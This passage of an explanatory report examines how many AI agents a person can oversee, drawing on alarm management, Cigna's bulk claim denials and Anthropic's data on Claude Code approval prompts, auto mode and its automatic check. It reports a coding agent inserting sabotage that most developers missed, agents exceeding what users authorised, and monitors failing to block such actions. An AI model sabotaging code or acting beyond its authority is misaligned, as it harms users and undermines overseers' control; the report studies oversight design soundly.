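where activity time is how long a robot works usefully after a command, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. An agent in the example makes a request every 120 seconds and needs 45 seconds of attention, so the fan-out is 120 / 45, or about 2.7. This is the earlier calculation turned round. Four agents are one and a half times what the engineer can handle, just as 90 minutes is one and a half times an hour.

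Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. They gave each participant 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average. People kept about 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at obstacles, 2.9 when they bounced off them, and 5.1 when they planned a path. Activity time rose almost in proportion, as it should if the controls alone determine how long each interaction takes. Participants competed for cash prizes, because earlier volunteers had not tried very hard, so these figures are closer to what people can do in a short burst than to what they can sustain over a working day. Designers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, applied it to choose fleet sizes, using measured times such as 51 seconds to replan a route.

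The formula holds only if the machines are alike and independent of one another, and if each gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell relaxed the last condition. Their version is

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

where neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops too far. Waiting time covers both the queue and the period before the operator notices that anything is wrong. If an agent works for 75 seconds between requests and never waits, the result is again 2.7. If each request waits 30 seconds, it falls to 2. In their simulation, in which one person supervised four military drones, waiting times reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators had not realised that a drone needed them. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, the reduction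 was 36%.

Average workloads can also hide the moments when several machines need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, estimates that one person helping ten robots with a test-tube task would be busy about 31% of the time, but warns that this average does not limit how many alerts can arrive at the same time.

The formula fails more seriously for AI agents. A careless approval raises the measured fan-out because the agent carries on at full speed, whereas a careless command to a robot lowers it because the robot runs into a tree and stops. A company that keeps adding agents until output stops growing may therefore settle on a number at which nobody reads anything before approving it. Neglect time is also hard to measure, since an agent that has misunderstood its task can go on producing tidy work for an hour. Agents are often not independent, either. The people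 Long and colleagues interviewed worked hard to divide tasks so that agents would not make conflicting edits, but they still lost track of which session was doing what.

Fan-out is therefore best used as an upper limit, which is how Cummings and Mitchell treat their own version. If the formula gives 2.7, four agents are too many, and even two may be.

Better displays can help a person keep track of more agents. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which agents are waiting and what each has done, and 16 developers tried short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they completed tickets (small units of work) at a 63% higher rate and ran one more agent at peak. Neither their sense of control nor their own rating of how well they redirected the agents improved significantly. The dashboard helped developers find the agent that needed help more quickly, but they still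 had to read the code.

### Alarm limits in process control

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades, because a control-room operator can receive alarms from thousands of sensors. On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm upset the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Over the next five hours the operators tried to keep a processing unit running while liquid accumulated in it. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, a pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously.

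The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or about one every five seconds for each operator if they shared them equally. HSE's short summary of the case, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists other problems too: a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. The operators had hours to shut the unit down, but someone silencing an alarm every few seconds is unlikely to ask why more liquid is entering a vessel than leaving it.

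Industry guidance now limits how many alarms each operator should receive. The main documents are the American standard ISA-18.2 and Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on the 2016 version of ISA-18.2 and EEMUA's third edition, sets a target of about one alarm per operator in ten minutes when the plant is stable. It rates about two as sub-optimal and anything higher as poor. More than ten in ten minutes is an "alarm flood", which lasts until the rate drops below five, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one. The target is low because an operator needs about ten minutes to work out what has happened, correct it and see the reading recover.

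| Situation | Alarms or requests per person in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Target in the guidance | about 1 |
| Upper limit for a long-term average | about 2 |
| Actual averages by industry, from the Energy Institute | 5 to 9 |
| Start of an alarm flood | more than 10 |
| Four agents that each ask 30 times an hour | 20 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes, alarms shared equally | about 125 |

The engineer in the example would spend the whole day in conditions that a refinery should tolerate less than 1% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because approving a small edit takes less work than diagnosing a pressure rise, and a limit of two requests in ten minutes would be far too strict for simple approvals. The limits also have a modest basis, since they come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees, according to the trade magazine *Chemical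 Engineering*. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) shows that real plants often exceed them several times over.

This has led to accidents at some of those plants. The same briefing describes a gas plant at Longford, Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998. Its operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day, or two to three every ten minutes, and routinely ignored them. During one incident they received 8,500.

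Companies that deploy agents would do better to borrow the method than the numbers. The plant engineers started with the time a proper response takes and derived a rate from it. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says an alarm should come early enough for the operator to finish responding before the situation gets worse. The guidance also sets separate limits for the average and the peak, and a company could do the same by checking its busiest ten minutes as well as its typical hour.

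### Review in name only

A designer can allow almost no time for a review and still record that one took place. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna had done this with a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). The system checks the test or treatment on each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. Cigna pays the claims that match and sends the rest to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

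Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 100 hours

of doctors' time. At five minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full working time of about 78 doctors for two months. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At five minutes each, that would have taken about 10,000 hours, and those two months contain only 1,416, nights included.

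Five minutes per claim is an assumption, but it is not long for a review. A later ProPublica investigation, reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group, found that Cigna's internal dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorisation (approval before treatment). Some of Cigna's doctors complained that they could not do those cases well in that time. Prior authorisations tend to involve more expensive care than PxDx claims, most of which were for a few hundred dollars, so they may take longer to review. But even at one minute each, the PxDx claims would have needed 5,000 hours.

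Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was created to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is denied care. In a statement that OPB broadcast, the company added that automation leaves its doctors more time for complex cases, and that a denial should not cost patients extra if they use providers in its network.

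Automating these decisions has a reasonable argument behind it. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said a full review could cost more than the claim, so Cigna had been paying these claims without one. He said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If the list is accurate, a doctor's signature adds nothing and a program could send the denial letter.

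But the list was sometimes wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for the blood test that had confirmed one patient's vitamin D deficiency, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal, so for nearly everyone the doctor's signature was the last check. Many states also require a doctor's review before an insurer denies a claim on medical grounds. If ProPublica's account is right, PxDx is automation abuse by the test set out earlier, because patients still depended on doctors to catch the list's errors and Cigna left those doctors no time to do it.

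The courts have not settled whether it was lawful. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) summarises their complaint as mass denial "without meaningful medical review". On 31 March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case. *Cigna's Answer to Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2025), which denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", lists the dismissed claims, including every plaintiff's claim for benefits under the federal law on employee health plans. Three plaintiffs also lost their remaining claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge agreed with Cigna that they had no standing to blame PxDx for their denials.

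The other plaintiffs could continue. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one more plaintiff, leaving two. Later that month, according to another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the parties were still gathering evidence, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were to testify once for both this case and a similar class action in Connecticut.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, and bars insurers from leaving it to an algorithm. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgement. These laws make signing denials in bulk harder to defend, but neither sets a minimum time for a review. An insurer could comply on paper by having a doctor open each file for five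 seconds, so regulators would need to ask how long doctors spent on reviews as well as whether they signed them.

### Why willing reviewers miss rare faults

Reviewers with enough time can still miss problems, because people are worse at detecting things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Participants looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

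The participants could take as long as they liked, but when tools were rare they gave up sooner, often in less time than it took on average to find one. Giving up early was a sensible habit to learn, since "no tool" was the right answer 99 times in 100, but it makes a reviewer likely to miss the tool in the one image that has one.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Many of the errors seem to have happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and did so before they had finished looking. Later experiments with harder images found that misses remained common even when people could correct them, so slips are probably only part of the explanation. Still, an agent may act within a second of a click, and a ten-second delay before an approved action runs would be an easy way to let reviewers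 catch their own slips.

People miss more as a monitoring session goes on. In the Mackworth experiments that Bainbridge cited, people watching a dial for occasional double jumps of its pointer missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

If one in a thousand of the agents' requests would do serious harm, an engineer who answers 120 an hour for eight hours will see about one harmful request a day, among some 960. If the engineer misses 30% of them, as Wolfe's participants did with targets ten times as common, a harmful action gets through every three or four working days. Reading a command differs from searching a picture, so the true miss rate could be higher or lower. But the incentive is the same, because someone who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve the great majority of its requests.

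Long and colleagues cite an experiment closer to the engineer's job. More than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage into its code, and 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitoring program displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. The experimenters attributed about two-thirds of the failures to minimal review, as one would expect from people who had learned that the code is usually fine.

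### Reducing the load

Running fewer agents is the simplest remedy. Going from four agents to three loses no reviewed work, because the engineer in the example can properly answer at most 80 requests an hour and three agents already produce 90. Going down to two agents, with 60 requests, reduces the maximum reviewed output by about a quarter, but the engineer could not have sustained that maximum anyway. With only one agent, the engineer would be free for more than half of the hour, but in gaps of about 75 seconds, which are too short for most other work. Long and colleagues found that people started running agents in parallel to fill such gaps, so a limit of one agent may not last unless the engineer has something else worth doing.

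Batching means that an agent saves up its requests and presents them together. In every review, the engineer spends some time remembering what the agent was doing. If that takes 15 of the 45 seconds, ten related requests need 15 + (10 × 30) = 315 seconds as a batch, compared with 450 one at a time. The load from four agents falls from 90 minutes an hour to 63, which is still more than the engineer has. But agents must either wait longer for an answer or carry on with work that the engineer may reject. Batching also makes it easy to decide a whole batch with a single click, as happened at Cigna, so the screen should require a separate decision on each item.

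Slowing the agents to half their pace would cut the load to 45 minutes. How much work this would lose depends on how much time the agents already spend waiting. Olsen and Wood ran their robots at different speeds, and multiplying speed by the average number of robots in motion gives a rough measure of the ground covered. For the robots that bounced off obstacles, cutting the speed to a fifth raised fan-out from 1.6 to 4.4 but reduced the ground covered by about 45%. For the simplest robots, cutting the speed to a third reduced the ground covered by only about 5%, because at full speed people could not keep even one of them moving all the time. Similarly, if an agent spends much of its day waiting for approval, slowing it may lose a company less work than the cut in speed suggests.

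Hiring more reviewers preserves the output but costs the most. If each reviewer spends 42 minutes an hour reviewing, four agents that create 90 minutes of review an hour need three reviewers, or two if the company accepts that they will be busy 75% of the time. With that many reviewers, the agents may no longer save any money. Each reviewer should follow particular agents, since two people who share one queue must both keep up with every task, and each may assume that the other has read the difficult request. Some slack in the reviewers' schedules is also useful. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several operators sharing a group of robots and found evidence, though only in a simulation, that operators may be more effective when working below maximum capacity.

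Whichever remedy a company chooses, the load on reviewers will rise again as the company adds agents, unless something enforces a limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a capacity budget for each reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on total review time, such as 100 hours a week, with everything else left in a queue. Because the cap applies to the hours actually worked, it protects reviewers even if the company has underestimated how long a review takes. The drawback is a backlog, which keeps growing if demand stays above the cap. But managers can see a backlog and have to decide what to do about it, whereas they can fail to notice for years that a review has shrunk to 1.2 seconds.

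If a company finds that none of this is worth the money for most of what its agents do, it can stop asking a person about those actions and keep the engineer's 42 minutes for the rest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this approach by comparing two hypothetical guards for the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. A reviewer with five requests has time to read each one, but a reviewer tired from five hundred approves a malicious action among them. The paper's results come from modelling rather than tests on people, and referring fewer actions helps only if the dangerous one is among the five.

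## Choosing which actions a person must approve

A company that wants its reviewers to answer fewer requests has to decide which of an agent's actions still need a person's approval. The best evidence on this choice comes from coding agents, because developers have answered many approval prompts from them. Most published figures come from Anthropic and concern its own product, Claude Code.

### The options

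The most cautious arrangement is for a person to approve every action. Claude Code worked roughly this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to change it. The agent asked before writing any file or running any command, so a developer who had given it a large task could not walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced an alternative in March 2026, called this default "purposefully conservative". Answering many prompts also makes people less attentive, an effect known as approval fatigue.

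A person can instead approve a plan. The agent studies the code, describes what it intends to do and waits for agreement before it changes anything. The developer then makes one decision about the approach instead of perhaps fifty about single commands, and that decision is usually easier. Someone who cannot tell what a long command does may still know whether she wants the login page rewritten. But even if a plan to "remove unused test data" is sensible, the agent can still carry it out on the wrong database.

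Another option is to ask only before actions that are irreversible or costly, which may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's programming interface and found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because a Claude model classified the actions without seeing what happened before or after each one. Such actions are also hard to recognise in advance, since a command that deletes a folder looks the same whether or not anyone has a backup.

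The company can also leave the decision to an automatic check, meaning a program or second model that allows or blocks an action in place of a person. Claude Code does this in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run unchecked, as do edits to files inside the project, because the developer can undo them. A second model judges nearly everything else. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, designed to err toward flagging, and reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session,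 Claude Code returns to asking the person about each action.

Finally, a person can let the agent run, watch it and interrupt when something looks wrong. Experienced users seem to move towards this approach. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when needed.

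That is plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions probably differed from the rest at the start. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which anyone can watch. But the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen attentively for that long, nor can anyone interrupt a deletion that takes half a second.

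The agent can share some of this work by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent is unsure, but an agent that is confident and wrong will carry on. People may also be less involved in more complex tasks. Among actions taken through the programming interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex ones.

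### How users answered the prompts

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company's March article had put the figure at 93%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

Many people had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run programs in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a program can do almost anything a command can. At some point, 62% had either bypassed the prompts entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

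Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users approve requests without reading them. The settings support this, but the approval rate alone does not, because most requests are harmless and even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous. People reject plans because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so a high rejection rate is a sign that they read plans, but it is weak evidence that they would spot a dangerous one.

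The agent can influence those opinions as well. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse a dataset with a coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were defensible. But if a firm has people approve plans to get an independent judgement, their approval may only repeat the agent's judgement.

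### A trial with one dangerous command

To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work with the agent in a test environment. They knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.)

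The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers stopped only 6 that the check had allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction.

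| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could stop a command, the two together would have stopped

137 + 800 + 6 = 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%.

The check alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person raised the rate by 0.6 percentage points.

That is less than one might expect if the check and the testers made unrelated mistakes. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. They would have stopped about 16 if they had spotted these as often as they spotted dangerous commands in general. The commands that got past the check were evidently harder for people to spot too, perhaps because they looked more ordinary.

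Six extra catches in 1,053 dangerous commands is about one in 175. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, people have to answer about 175,000 prompts for each extra catch, which takes nearly 2,200 hours at 45 seconds per prompt. Some companies might accept that much review to protect their customer records, but few would do so to avoid losing an afternoon's work.

The study is an imperfect guide to real work. The testers were not working in their own code, had nothing to lose if the command ran, and could not recognise, for example, the name of a database their employer's business depends on. A developer who would have to repair the damage might check more carefully. But people also tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so the study could overstate or understate how carefully developers check commands at work.

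Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the results cannot show whether a few people are reliably good at spotting them, which a company would want to know before choosing its reviewers. The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. An outside firm ran the sessions, but Anthropic commissioned them, sells the product and published the results when announcing the change they supported.

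The check's 89% needs more caution than the testers' 13.6%, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The score means little without the rate of false alarms, which the August article does not give for the trial. In March, Anthropic reported that the check had wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Independent tests point to the same weakness. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the checks in three coding agents approved between 54% and 93% of actions that exceeded the user's authority, mostly where nobody had stated the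 limits of that authority.

Even so, developers working in their own code would have to be more than six times as good as these testers to match the check on clearly dangerous commands. An improvement that large seems unlikely, given that few developers noticed their coding agent's sabotage in the experiment described earlier.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. At the level of damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained a harmful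 action that the user had not explicitly requested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, which are not a random sample, so they are not rates for ordinary use. Suppose developers ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 300 of the automatic ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in about 6 manual sessions and about 7 automatic ones, giving automatic mode the higher rate. The article does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so the real numbers could just as easily widen the reported gap.

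Users also chose the mode themselves. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where an error is more likely to be serious whoever approves it. If users follow this advice, manual approval would look worse than it is. Auto mode sessions may be longer and contain more actions, each with some chance of going wrong, which would make auto mode look worse. The comparison shows no sign of a surge in harm under auto mode, which is reassuring, but it cannot establish that auto mode caused the difference.

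### When a person and an AI do better together

The tiny gain from adding a person in the trial fits a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23).

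When people were better than the AI at a task, combining the two outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people distinguished birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people managed 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

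In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's. An approval prompt placed behind an automatic check works differently, because either one can stop an action and a careless person cannot let through what the check has blocked. That protection disappears if the person can overrule a block. If the testers had been able to do so and had decided as they did in the trial, the number of dangerous commands stopped would have fallen from 937 to 143. A warning would presumably have made them more careful, although it was not enough for most developers in the sabotage experiment. Anthropic restricts users' ability to overrule blocks on some actions. In auto mode, a user cannot simply approve sending secrets to an outside address, and has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

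*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some details may be wrong.

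In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, and as of 2024 only three experiments had divided the task in advance, with an inconclusive result. But it suggests that a reviewer is more useful when asked about things the check doesn't cover than when asked for a second opinion on the same question. For example, the check can detect that a command is destructive, but the developer may be the only one who knows that the finance team needs the affected table until Friday.

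### Were the prompts automation abuse?

Prompting for approval of every action fits the earlier test for automation abuse fairly well. The agent took over the programming, and the developer got the leftover role of approving or rejecting its actions dozens of times an hour. A dangerous command ran if the developer approved it. Prompts were the default in February 2026, and developers had been relying on them for months when Anthropic published its trial in August. In *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, the developer timwei (2026) repeats a joke about "Yes engineers", whose job is to press "yes" after each step, and quotes Claude Code's own guide to good practice: "After the tenth approval you're clicking through rather than reviewing."

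The approval prompts can reasonably be defended. Anthropic chose them out of caution, when nobody had much experience of letting an agent run commands. They gave new users a chance to learn what the agent does, which has some value even if the prompts catch few problems. Users could switch them off, and a developer who works alone is both designer and operator, so no manager has put that person in an impossible job. Version control and backups also meant that safety often did not depend on the user's approval.

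A good motive does not settle whether the prompts were automation abuse, just as it did not settle the question for the weight-on-wheels lockout. Users could switch the prompts off, but that is also a weak defence, because before auto mode the alternatives were a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), which took work to configure, or no checks at all. How much depended on the person's approval matters most. For someone building a hobby website with every version saved, the prompts were mostly a nuisance. But a company committed automation abuse if it connected the agent to its live systems and wrote "a developer approves every command" into its security policy without ever testing how well developers did this. That company bears more of the responsibility than Anthropic does.

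Anthropic began to remove the prompts on 14 August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already set a different default kept it, and large organisations at first had to opt in, so that their administrators could review the change. According to timwei, an update on 25 September extended the default to every plan. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

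For routine actions, replacing an untested person with a tested check seems to solve the problem. A company that has estimated what the check will miss, and can accept those misses, no longer needs anyone to do an impossible task. It is like the firm that has a program refuse large refunds and accepts the losses on small ones.

Yet some companies will turn on auto mode and still assume that a developer would notice if the agent did something terrible, even though the developer must now notice it without being shown. If the check keeps blocking the agent, Claude Code hands the decisions back to a developer who may have followed none of the work, which is already in trouble by then, much like Bainbridge's plant operator. Even a willing user may know little about what the check does. One night it stopped Claude from searching timwei's computer for saved passwords, and timwei realised that he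 used auto mode every day but could hardly say what it was protecting him from.

In its August article, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves, rather than rely on the check, for "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure." It had conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who was carefully approving every action.

Testers in the trial stopped one dangerous command in seven, so it seems odd to reserve the most dangerous actions for people. A reviewer who checks one database change a day, knows that it matters and has half an hour for it would probably catch more than the testers, who were responding to a stream of routine requests. The trial did not test this, however, and even testers who met the dangerous command early in a session missed it about 83% of the time. A company that reserves these actions for people should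 therefore test its own reviewers with planted errors.

The advice also creates a new leftover task. The user has to realise that a high-stakes change is coming and switch to manual approval first, while working in a mode designed not to interrupt. Anyone who forgets will seem to have relied on the agent too much. A company can avoid this by putting the decision into the settings. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule makes the agent request approval for a given tool, and a "deny" rule blocks the tool; both apply in every mode. Removing the prompts is a second case of abuse only where the company still counts on a person to stop an action but has removed their chance to do so.

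### A rule for sorting actions

The company therefore needs to sort the agent's actions before the agent starts work. The following rule sorts them by whether someone can undo them and how much harm a mistake would do.

1. If the agent never has a good reason to take the action, block it with a fixed rule.
2. If someone can undo the action completely before it harms anyone, let the agent go ahead and have a person review the finished work.
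3. If a mistake could do harm before anyone undoes it, but the company could bear the worst likely loss, leave the action to the automatic check.
4. If the company could not bear that loss, first look for a way to make the action reversible. If there is none, have the check screen it and a person approve it.

Several of the actions in the table resemble incidents that Anthropic has described from its own use of Claude.

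| Action of the coding agent | Can someone undo it? | Worst likely result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the project | Yes, from the saved versions | An hour's work to repair | Nobody in advance; a developer reviews the finished change |
| Merge a change into the team's shared code | Yes, but colleagues may build on it first | A morning's disruption for the team | Automatic check, after the tests pass |
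| Cancel a job on shared computers | No | Someone else loses a day of computing | Automatic check, which blocks jobs the agent did not start |
| Delete old branches (separate lines of work) from the shared server | Only if a copy exists | A colleague loses weeks of work | Agent archives a copy first; then the automatic check |
| Change the structure of the live customer database | Often not | Customers' records are lost | A developer, after a trial run on a copy |
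| Post internal code on a public website | No, since others may have copied it | Secrets become public | Fixed rule blocks it |

Only the database change needs a person's approval beforehand. The branches would have needed approval too, but archiving them takes almost no effort and protects the colleague better than a tired developer's approval would. Another company might sort the same actions differently. If cancelling a job would waste a month of computing, for example, that would also need approval beforehand.

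The rule should produce few enough requests that people can read them. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the engineer who received 120 requests an hour from four agents would see about one irreversible action an hour, and many of those would be too minor to need approval. The sample came from a different mix of work, so a company should count how many of its own agents' actions are irreversible.

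Fixed rules will still misclassify some actions, because a rule may recognise a database command when the agent types it but miss the same command inside a script. For the few actions that need a person's approval, withholding the password to the live database is safer, because the agent cannot make the change until a developer supplies it.

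## Giving the person the power, time and information to intervene

A developer who holds the password to a live database can refuse to supply it, but has to know when to refuse. Anyone who oversees an automated system needs the authority to stop it, enough time to do so, and information that does not come from the system itself. Authority includes both permission to stop the system and a working control for doing so.

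A person may have two of power, time and information but lack the third. When a failed weight-on-wheels sensor blocks the thrust reversers, the pilot knows that the aircraft has landed but has no power to deploy them. The Metrorail controller had a radio and a warning, but thought that overruling the policy would risk his job. The invoice clerk could reject any payment, but saw only the information the agent had supplied.

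### How Patriot shot down two allied aircraft

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The psychologist John Hawley has more than 35 years of experience with the system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft and mistakes are much more likely.

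When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for people to direct each interception. The apparent success made the Army trust the system far more. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of automated air defence, but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training to be more cautious.

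During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

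*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), which presents the British inquiry's findings, reports that Patriot's software used very broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and that the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could also have challenged the aircraft using a second, unencrypted code shared by all coalition aircraft, but those codes had not been loaded into the battery's system. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

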